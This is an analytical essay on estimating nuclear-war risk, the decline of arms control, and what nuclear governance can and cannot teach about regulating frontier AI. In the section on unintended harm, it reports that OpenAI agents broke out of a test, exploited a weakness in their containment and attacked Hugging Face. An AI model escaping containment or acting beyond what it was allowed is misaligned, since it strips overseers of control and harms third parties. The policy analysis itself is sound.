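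Events seldom show whose estimate was right. The experts of 2005 put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent. None came, but there was a four-in-five chance of that even if their estimate was exactly right. In 2022, American intelligence agencies reportedly thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew first, so nobody can check the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) points out that forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with results, and that they have almost no results to use for nuclear war.

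The medians also hide enormous disagreement. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that someone in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie paper. That year another group of forecasters, recruited by the prediction website Metaculus, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, according to the site's *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*.

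Carnegie then held three workshops with 36 experts and forecasters to see whether breaking the question into steps would bring their answers closer. Each hypothetical crisis was set in 2029 and began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of each further step, from another 100 deaths to a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region and finally an attack on an American state. Their answers still varied widely. Better calculation would not have resolved the differences, because the participants disagreed about how a war would escalate and whether anyone could stop it after the first nuclear weapon was used.

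Newer polls are larger but reveal less about the size of the risk. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries in late 2025, and 22 per cent expected a state or a terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This share does not measure how likely respondents thought nuclear use was. If all 447 had put the chance at 30 per cent, none would have expected it to happen. A United Nations survey in early 2026 drew about 1,300 responses, and 76 per cent expected a significant share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The UN asked about large wars of any kind, and its report describes the results as perceptions of risk.

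### Whether survival hides the danger

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that the past looks safer than it was because nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone. People estimate the danger from asteroids or giant volcanic eruptions by counting how many have occurred, but they can count only in a world where somebody survived. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that left nobody to observe them. If a nuclear war would also have left nobody, eighty years without one might be what any observer would see, however dangerous the world was.

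The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), but accepts that survivors of a dangerous world will tend to have a record with too few disasters. Suppose a supervolcano has a 10 per cent chance of erupting in each generation, and each eruption has an even chance of killing everyone. A generation then has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of surviving one. Eruptions will therefore have occurred in only 5 out of 95 surviving generations, or 5.3 per cent, about half the true rate.

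But people in such a world would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations. If the true eruption rate were 5 per cent, they would have an 8 per cent chance. The fact that they survived is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. If p is the chance of an eruption in each generation and q is the chance of surviving one, the probability of k eruptions in n generations, none of them fatal, is proportional to

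p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

The last term does not depend on p, so it cannot favour one eruption rate over another. The survivors should estimate p from how often eruptions have occurred, as they would estimate a coin's bias from how often it has come up heads.

Thomas also explains why the shadow seems convincing. Someone who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, because he would not have found them otherwise. If he had picked the same ten at random in their youth, their long lives would be good evidence for the diet. Believers in the shadow think humanity is like the centenarians, since observers can only find that they survived. Thomas replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that whether they could have had different evidence does not matter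 in itself.

His reply is persuasive, but the case of nuclear war does not depend on it. A war in 1962 would have killed a vast number of people, but many others, especially in the southern hemisphere, would have survived and could have written its history. If, contrary to Thomas, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone alive today in their world, the strength of the evidence from 80 years of peace depends on how many people would be alive today had there been a nuclear war. If there would be nobody, the safe and dangerous worlds remain equally likely. If there would be a tenth as many people as there are after peace, the probability of the safe world rises to 58 per cent. If there would be half as many, it rises to 74 per cent, not far below the original 82. The number who would have survived a war in the 1980s is less certain, because arsenals were much larger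 and the resulting famine could have reached every region.

Near misses are not hidden in this way, since people survive them and can record them. The number on record is a fair guide to how often they happen, apart from those that governments have kept secret. In Thomas's formula, a near miss takes the place of an eruption, and q is the chance that it ends safely. Nobody knows q, and believers in luck and believers in design disagree about it.

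### How safeguards change the odds

Safeguards and luck can both have contributed to the same outcome. Suppose the Cold War brought ten dangerous incidents, each with a 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war without safeguards. The chance of surviving all ten would be 11 per cent. If safeguards stopped nine in ten of the failures that would have led to war, the risk in each incident would fall to 2 per cent and the chance of surviving all ten would rise to 82 per cent. If they stopped only half, the chance of survival would be 35 per cent. Survival would take some luck in every case, but much less with good safeguards.

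A general who says the system worked and a historian who says the world had a lucky escape could both be right. They disagree about how many failures the safeguards stopped. The number can differ from one incident to another, and a few safeguards, such as the armed bomber over Thule, added new dangers.

Models and surveys give some idea of which safeguards would help. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, Barrett and colleagues tested two in a model of inadvertent war. One would make it easier to tell a real submarine attack from a false alarm, and the other would keep forces on lower alert part of the time. Both reduced the risk of inadvertent war, though the researchers warned that someone should check whether they would make a deliberate attack more likely.

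The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 per cent, while superforecasters estimated 15 per cent. The experts expected a 20 per cent cut if every nuclear state reviewed its own forces for ways a weapon might be used by accident or mistake, and thought that six measures together would halve the risk. These estimates are opinions, but few of the people who have thought hardest about the danger seem to regard it as pure chance.

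### Evidence that would change minds

The most useful new evidence would be complete records of false alarms, especially Soviet ones. The American counts in Barrett and colleagues' appendix cover only 1977 to 1983. The case for design would be much stronger if the records showed that officers usually dismissed alarms early, with several checks left, and that each repair made serious alarms rarer. If alarms often reached the last check, or supposedly independent checks kept failing together, even people who credit design would have to concede that the margin was thin. Better testimony about individual incidents, such as the one aboard B-59, would also help.

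More years of peace would only slowly show whether design or luck prevented nuclear war. In the example with a safe and a dangerous world, one more year without nuclear war would raise the probability that we live in the safe one from 82.3 to 82.6 per cent, and eighty more years would raise it to 96 per cent. A nuclear war next year would lower it to 19 per cent.

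## Whether the nuclear danger ended or only fell

Treating all the years since 1945 alike ignores the possibility that the risk of nuclear war changed in 1991. The end of the Cold War may have ended the period of acute danger, in which case the annual risk fell then and has stayed low. Or it may only have interrupted that period, with the risk falling while Washington and Moscow were on good terms and rising again since they fell out.

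### What has stayed down

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 per cent, from about 70,300 at the peak in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). About 9,745 of the remaining warheads were available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

| Country | Usable warheads | Including retired | Likely trend in usable warheads |
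|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Falling slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | Rising |
| France | 290 | 370 | Steady |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | Rising |
| India | 190 | 190 | Rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Rising |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Steady |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Rising |

Most of the reduction in nuclear warheads happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit recent treaties for it. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

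Some of the most dangerous deployments ended too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that American bombers came off alert in 1992 and that each of the 400 American missiles in silos now carries a single warhead. Single-warhead missiles are poor weapons for a first strike. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the large increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons that the Pentagon predicted around 2021 has not happened. In the war that NATO rehearsed in Able Archer 83, the Soviet Union attacked West Germany across a border that no longer exists.

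No government has used a nuclear weapon in the 35 years since the Soviet Union dissolved. Like the longer record since 1945, this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The danger has also fallen less than the number of warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, and a war fought with those alone would ruin both countries.

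### The end of the treaties

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The current US plan, Golden Dome, is far more ambitious. The Federation of American Scientists considers such a space-based shield "fundamentally incompatible" with accepting mutual vulnerability.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia has since built the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry several nuclear or conventional warheads. It has fired the conventional version at Ukraine and stationed the missile in Belarus.

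That left New START, signed in 2010, which let each country deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The two governments extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, but Russia suspended it on 21 February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia blamed American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States stopped sending its data too. Russia still seems to have kept close to the limits. The State Department judged only that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

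In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States wanted a new treaty that also covered China, as well as Russia's shorter-range weapons. Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, an American arms control official, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

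Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same view 41 years earlier (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

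The United States and Russia could now deploy many more warheads without building any. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its silo missiles to 800, add 400 to 500 to its submarines and load up to 800 weapons onto bombers. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. A full increase is unlikely, because it would be slow and would leave commanders with fewer ways to fire a small number of warheads. But about half the American silo missiles could carry three warheads each, the minimum an attacker needs to destroy more missiles than it fires.

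### China's build-up

China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and 620 a year later. It also had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and according to the Pentagon it had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. In 2022 the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,000 usable warheads by 2030. China had always kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but Kristensen and Korda think it may now have deployed up to 34 warheads.

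They interpret these deployments, and the early-warning system China is developing, as an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. By Schelling's reasoning, a stronger second-strike capability should make war less likely. But early warning would also expose China to false alarms like NORAD's in 1979.

A third large arsenal makes it harder to agree on numbers. Suppose three countries have a, b and c warheads, and two of them each want as many as both their rivals combined:

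a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c

If three countries have a, b and c warheads, and the first two each want at least as many as their two rivals combined, then a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c. Adding these gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, which is impossible unless c is zero. The two superpowers could agree on equal totals in 1991, but no totals can satisfy two governments that both reason this way. They could stop trying to match their rivals and rely on submarines that an attacker cannot find, since beyond a certain point extra warheads add little. But American politics is moving toward a larger arsenal, and in 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended a broad range of options for enlarging it. China refuses to negotiate until the American and Russian arsenals have shrunk.

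### Threats and tests

Putin repeatedly made nuclear threats in 2024 to curb Western support for Ukraine, according to Defense News' *Russia flaunts doomsday weapons to curb Western support for Ukraine* (2024). He has not carried them out, and the support continued. But the main argument for saying the nuclear danger ended in 1991 was that Moscow and Washington no longer had a dispute worth a nuclear war. By making these threats, Putin is telling his rivals that they have one again.

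The long pause in nuclear testing is also in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered his officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but he gave the order to the wrong department. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, describe how some people thought he meant setting off nuclear explosions and others thought he meant testing missiles.

The United States accuses China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, while China says it honours its moratorium on testing. In the autumn of 2026 American officials described an experiment in Nevada meant to help them detect such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Engineers set off ordinary explosives in a large cavity about 300 metres underground. A government can hide a small nuclear test in such a cavity, because the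 empty space weakens the tremor that reaches foreign seismographs. Washington had still not made clear whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

### The 2026 review conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members met in New York for four weeks until 22 May 2026. They came close to an agreement, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). Much of the remaining dispute was over one sentence, which said Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Americans insisted that the document criticize Iran. The Iranians rejected the sentence and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on their nuclear plants, which were under IAEA safeguards (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The conference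 president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision, and he called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments from the review conference's draft. The last version no longer criticised growing arsenals or mentioned a successor to New START or human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

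The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, and the treaty survived similar failures in 2015 and 2022. The attacks on Iran may matter more, because they showed that a government trying to build a bomb may suffer heavy losses for it, but also that two nuclear states would bomb a country without nuclear weapons. In the earlier formula for proliferation, q > c / L, the attacks raise both c, the cost of building a bomb, and L, the loss from lacking one, so they could discourage some governments from building a bomb and persuade others to build one.

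### Three readings of the record

The main believers that deterrence still works are the nuclear governments. All nine appear determined to keep their arsenals indefinitely, and the American defence strategy of January 2026 promised to modernise the country's nuclear forces with deterrence in mind. Someone can believe in deterrence without regretting the end of New START. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that the treaty's limits suited a time before China rapidly expanded its arsenal and North Korea had a usable nuclear force.

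The best evidence for deterrence is that no nuclear power has used its nuclear weapons in a conflict since 1945. But SIPRI, quoted in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026), says that fighting between India and Pakistan is "challenging nuclear deterrence logic". The fighting does not refute Jervis and other theorists, who never expected deterrence to prevent every small war, but it does mean that two nuclear states took a risk of escalation that deterrence was supposed to make them avoid.

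Arms control specialists argue that nuclear peace needs constant upkeep. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) that governments still voice support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty but do too little to carry it out. Deep Cuts' *After the New START treaty* credits New START and its predecessors with making the US and Russian arsenals more predictable, and warns of a three-way arms race without such treaties. Since New START's data exchanges ended, both countries have had more reason to plan for the worst.

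The negotiations that keep nuclear danger down fail when they are needed most. In the past, Washington and Moscow usually negotiated over nuclear weapons despite their other disputes. Russia now says it will discuss them only if American policy towards it changes as a whole, and in 2024 China broke off nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

Some scholars of international relations, building on the work of Nathan Sears, think that the world is locked into a technology that will eventually fail. In 1946 there was too little agreement about the bomb's danger for governments to give it up. By the time more people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had come to depend on nuclear weapons. A technology is often easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

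Nuclear weapons probably also make major wars rarer while making the worst war far more destructive. At an annual risk of 0.5 per cent, a president who serves four years faces a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, and a generation of thirty years faces 14 per cent. Each generation enjoys the peace and leaves most of the danger to later ones, which have the same incentive to pass it on. Voters do not press for change either. Howard Schuman and his colleagues wrote in 1986 that survey respondents saw nuclear war as a problem for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

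South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs and the United States gave up its biological weapons, so governments are not always locked into keeping such weapons. But both had little use for the weapons they gave up, and nobody has found a way to convince Russia or the United States that they have little use for nuclear arms. The argument that governments are locked in is weaker on the size of the risk, because countries can keep their weapons for centuries while becoming less likely to use them against each other, as Britain and the United States have.

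The nuclear danger fell in 1991 but did not end. The evidence since then best supports the view that keeping the danger low takes continued upkeep. The arms cuts of the 1990s have lasted, but the good relations that made them possible have not, and most of the agreements meant to preserve the cuts are no longer in force. How far the danger has risen since 1991 is much less certain, because nobody had a reliable estimate of it then or has one now.

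### How the risk adds up

These readings imply different patterns of risk over time. The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the pattern.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of avoiding it for 35 years | For 100 years | For 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| Steady at 0.5% | 84% | 61% | Under 1% |
| 0.1% for thirty years, then 1% for ten, repeating | 92% | 75% | 4% |
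| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of its value every year | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, but never falls below 0.1% | 90% | 84% | 34% |

Someone who believes in deterrence may expect a steady 0.1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, and could reasonably accept the resulting 90 per cent chance of avoiding one over the next century. But the risk accumulates, and over a thousand years war becomes more likely than not. The lock-in argument can therefore hold even if the annual risk is low, as long as it never goes away.

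The repeating pattern is closest to what arms control specialists fear. About three-quarters of the risk falls in the ten bad years of each cycle, so a hotline or a limit on warheads that lasts through a bad decade is worth far more than one that works only in good decades.

The cumulative risk of nuclear war stops growing only if the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero. Thirty-five years without nuclear war cannot show whether that is happening, because such a record was likely under every pattern in the table. Many decades in which crises and nuclear threats became rarer would be better evidence. The 1990s and 2000s could have been the start of such a period, but the war in Ukraine interrupted it.

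## How AI differs as a thing to be limited and inspected

The agreements that helped reduce the nuclear danger mostly covered things that inspectors or satellites could count, such as missiles, silos and kilograms of plutonium. Anyone who wants similar limits on AI has to say what inspectors would count. AI company leaders encourage the nuclear comparison. Sam Altman of OpenAI often cites the IAEA when people ask how to regulate AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful models to nuclear material that could be used in weapons.

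Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both study nuclear policy, answered them in Foreign Affairs in September 2026. In their essay, which the news site Minval published in Russian translation, they argue that nuclear materials are much easier to track than the components of AI, that governments built the bomb while private companies are building AI, and that AI has far more uses. They also think the comparison makes the nuclear record look better than it was. South Korea and Taiwan, for instance, gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, including a threat to end military support.

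### Seven properties

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each is built around its model weights, a file of numbers learned from data.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None, since a small sample can start a culture | Advanced chips, above all for training |
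| Ease of copying | Hard, since every bomb needs its own fissile material | Easy, since germs multiply | Very easy, since weights are a file |
| Visible test or use | Large explosions shake the ground | Trials and even attacks may go unnoticed at first | Often nothing that outsiders would see |
| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Medicine, farming and brewing | Nearly every industry |
| Who develops it | Governments | Governments, using civilian science | Mainly private companies |
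| Speed of change | Slow, with designs lasting decades | Faster since genetic engineering | New leading models within months |
| Acts by itself | No | Some germs spread, but none can plan | Yes, when set up as an agent |

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn (2025) point out in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. AI is useful in almost every industry, so strict limits on it would cost more and meet more opposition than limits on nuclear power. People also adopt AI quickly. ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

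The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments, which already controlled most of the important nuclear plants, but a government that signed a treaty on AI would have to make private companies obey it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

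In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, but voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their unlawful orders. The head of an AI company decides whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and answers mainly to investors. Gibbons acknowledges that a release causes harm much less directly than a launch. But a release is harder to take back once people have downloaded the model.

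### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

The strongest parallel between AI and nuclear weapons is AI's dependence on chips. To train a frontier model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Good engineers can't train one without the chips, just as a bomb design is no use without plutonium.

The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. NVIDIA dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan dominates their production. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the argument of Sastry and colleagues that governments can therefore control hardware in a way that they cannot control data or algorithms.

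Several proposals build on this. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would allow only countries with strong enough domestic rules to own powerful chips. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together keep essential inputs from countries that stay out.

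Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. A few kilograms of plutonium that seem to be missing may be only a measurement error, but chips can be counted. If inspectors recorded each one as it left the factory and later found 9,900 where the owner had declared 10,000, they would know that 100 were missing.

### Where the parallel breaks

A nuclear warhead gives off neutrons, which Soviet physicists detected from a helicopter in 1989, but a crate of chips emits no such radiation. A large data centre is easier to find because it uses a lot of electricity, but smugglers move chips in small lots. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced NVIDIA chips to China despite American export controls.

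The amount of hardware a developer needs is not fixed either. The computation in a training run is roughly

N × s × t

where N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each performs per second and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train and each chip manages 4 × 10^14 a second. A run of 100 days then needs about 29,000 chips. A developer who is willing to wait 200 days needs only half as many. If researchers also find ways to halve the computation every year, then after three years about 3,600 chips could do the work in the original 100 days.

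These figures are invented, but they show why a limit on chips would need constant revision. A limit set at 29,000 chips would soon miss dangerous projects, while one set at 3,600 would require inspectors to visit many more owners with no interest in frontier AI. By contrast, better designs can reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb, perhaps to as little as 3.5 kilograms, but physics prevents that amount from halving every year.

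The most serious difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI can be copied. Stalin still needed plutonium after his spies stole a bomb design, but a spy who copies the weights of a frontier model has the finished system. He needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer used to train it. Sastry and colleagues accept that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to this, and say that it could undermine controls on hardware. They apply the reasoning behind controls on fissile material to chips, but don't claim that the two are the same kind of thing.

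The United States once used export controls to try to stop the spread of encryption, the software that keeps messages secret. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report by Vermeer (2024), the government could not stop people from sharing algorithms and open-source programs, and American free speech protections made the controls legally doubtful. Vermeer warns against any plan for AI that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights.

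Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. They argue that AI has no such input, because Chinese companies may eventually make equally good chips and better algorithms can partly replace hardware. This overstates the difference, since fissile material was never fully out of reach either, as Pakistan and North Korea showed, and the consultants of 1946 asked only for arrangements that would last a decade or two. Chips can probably serve as a similar point of control for some years. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls gain time, but doubt that controls can stop AI from spreading.

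They also object that governments would have no line to defend as clear as the one for nuclear weapons. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas what a government gains by evading AI controls rises gradually with the AI's performance and may have no strategic plateau like that of nuclear arms. A country without the best chips can still use last year's models for intelligence, logistics and drones. Limits on frontier training would not prevent these uses, so they are worth having only if the gravest dangers come from the most capable systems.

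### An atomic agency for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has joined Altman in holding up the IAEA as a guide. Such an agency could set safety standards, do technical research and inspect data centres. Hatz found the idea all over the academic literature, along with the same objections to it:

- The IAEA has often struggled to enforce its own rules.
- Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.
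- AI may change faster than an institution can respond.
- Private companies play a much larger part.
- Governments disagree about the danger.

Many of the scholars she reviewed therefore expect several overlapping bodies to share the work.

People who propose an agency also tend to confuse two jobs. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates the IAEA's safeguards, which check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, from arms control, in which countries check each other's promises. Safeguards depend on the idea of diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. This is hard to apply to AI, because the same model on the same chips can do peaceful and harmful work within the same minute.

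An agency could avoid this problem by monitoring the size of training runs instead. Any very large run without a licence would then be a violation, like an unauthorised uranium mine under the 1946 plan. But the agency could learn much less about what people did with a model after training.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are good examples to follow for most uses of AI. An airline follows international rules because it wants to land in other countries. A government that expected a secret AI model to give it an advantage over a rival would have no comparable reason to follow a standard, and nuclear inspectors had to deal with the same problem.

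### Where AI is closer to biology

Once a model exists, controlling it is more like controlling germs. Knowledge of how to build models spreads through papers, software and people who change jobs. A frontier training site is large and unusual, but someone with a copied model can run it in a rented data centre that also serves banks and hospitals.

Vermeer thinks that if AI becomes easy to obtain but remains very dangerous, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide than those for nuclear technology. In the 1970s scientists worried that microbes with altered DNA might cause cancer in people. Laboratories around the world voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and in 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work under restrictions. Vermeer attributes this success to a fairly small group of researchers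 who agreed that the risks were real. AI researchers agree less about the risks of their work.

Asilomar was also less of a success than it looked. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus while their government was expanding a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make weapons. Scientists later called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos in ways that children would inherit, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about his work and not stopped him. He had broken Chinese regulations and went to prison for three years, but only after the babies were born. Scientific norms can slow people who share them, but they give little protection against a secret state programme or one determined researcher.

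A ban on harmful AI would probably have to define what it forbids by purpose, as Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does. It might forbid governments to hold a model for attacking power grids or designing germs. The quantity of germs a government holds is at least one clue to their purpose, but the number of copies of a model reveals very little. A company can use a model to find and repair flaws in its own software, and a criminal can use an identical copy to break in.

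The developer can instead choose who gets the model. According to Gibbons, Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 with only a limited group, so that trusted users could fix weaknesses in their systems. This resembles the list of nuclear exports that suppliers would sell only under safeguards. Limiting access this way works only until someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

### When nobody intends the harm

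A purpose-based ban assumes that a weapon's danger lies in what its owner intends. Some of the danger from AI may come from the system itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI had intended only to test them. A treaty that prohibited holding AI for hostile purposes would not have covered the test.

Germs can also do harm that nobody intended. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk would have killed just as many people if the laboratory had been making a vaccine, which the Convention allows. Governments manage that risk with rules on sealed rooms, air filters and protective clothing, which apply to a dangerous germ whatever the scientist wants it for. Similar rules for AI would cover how developers isolate a model while testing it, which tests it must pass before release, and how much computation they may use without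 permission.

Gibbons takes a stricter standard from the American military, which uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. She thinks that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same treatment. But she concludes that surety is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons, because armies keep them from nearly everyone, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

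An electronic lock on a warhead has to resist a thief, a rogue officer or a crash, but not the warhead itself. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, found and used a weakness in the system meant to contain them. Engineers who test a containment system against one model therefore cannot assume that it will hold against the next, more capable one.

A purpose-based ban could still help against deliberate misuse. It would let governments condemn an open programme to build AI for attacking hospitals or making germ weapons, and would push such work into secrecy, as the Biological Weapons Convention did with the Soviet programme. It would do almost nothing about a model that causes harm while its owner uses it for a legal purpose.

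### What the critics leave standing

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Her main finding is that many of them do not try to copy nuclear institutions, but use the comparison in three other ways.

Stafford and colleagues combined concepts from arms race theory and the economics of patent races. They found that investing in safety can sometimes increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

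Ord drew a warning from his study of how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme. He concluded that AI companies should not put off safety research until just before they build powerful systems, because their secrets would leak, leaving them little time to do the research before rivals caught up.

The third use is to make radical ideas respectable. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the 1946 idea of international control, partly because a great power once seriously proposed it.

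This answers critics who think that any large difference makes the comparison worthless, since a difference can itself be the lesson. It is a weaker answer to Horowitz and Kahn, who object mainly to using the nuclear regime as a template. Hatz's sample also favours the comparison, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear domain and excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. It is therefore not surprising that most of the writers she sampled found the comparison useful.

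Baker replies most directly to the critics in a 2023 study of nuclear verification, which Hatz summarises. He argues that governments could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as the nuclear problems they have already solved, if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Hickey adds a lesson from the INF Treaty, that rules are easier to check when permitted and forbidden systems look different, so engineers should try to design them that way.

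Baker's claim depends on unfinished work. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which assessed AI risks for the US government, told an interviewer that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today (Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). Baker and Harris can both be right. Seismographs and satellites were not good enough for some treaties governments discussed in the 1960s, and Panda notes that politics has usually been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

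### Declared training runs

Daley examines what checking might involve by imagining that the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. An undeclared run above that amount would be a violation. Both countries could keep developing AI while being less easily surprised by each other.

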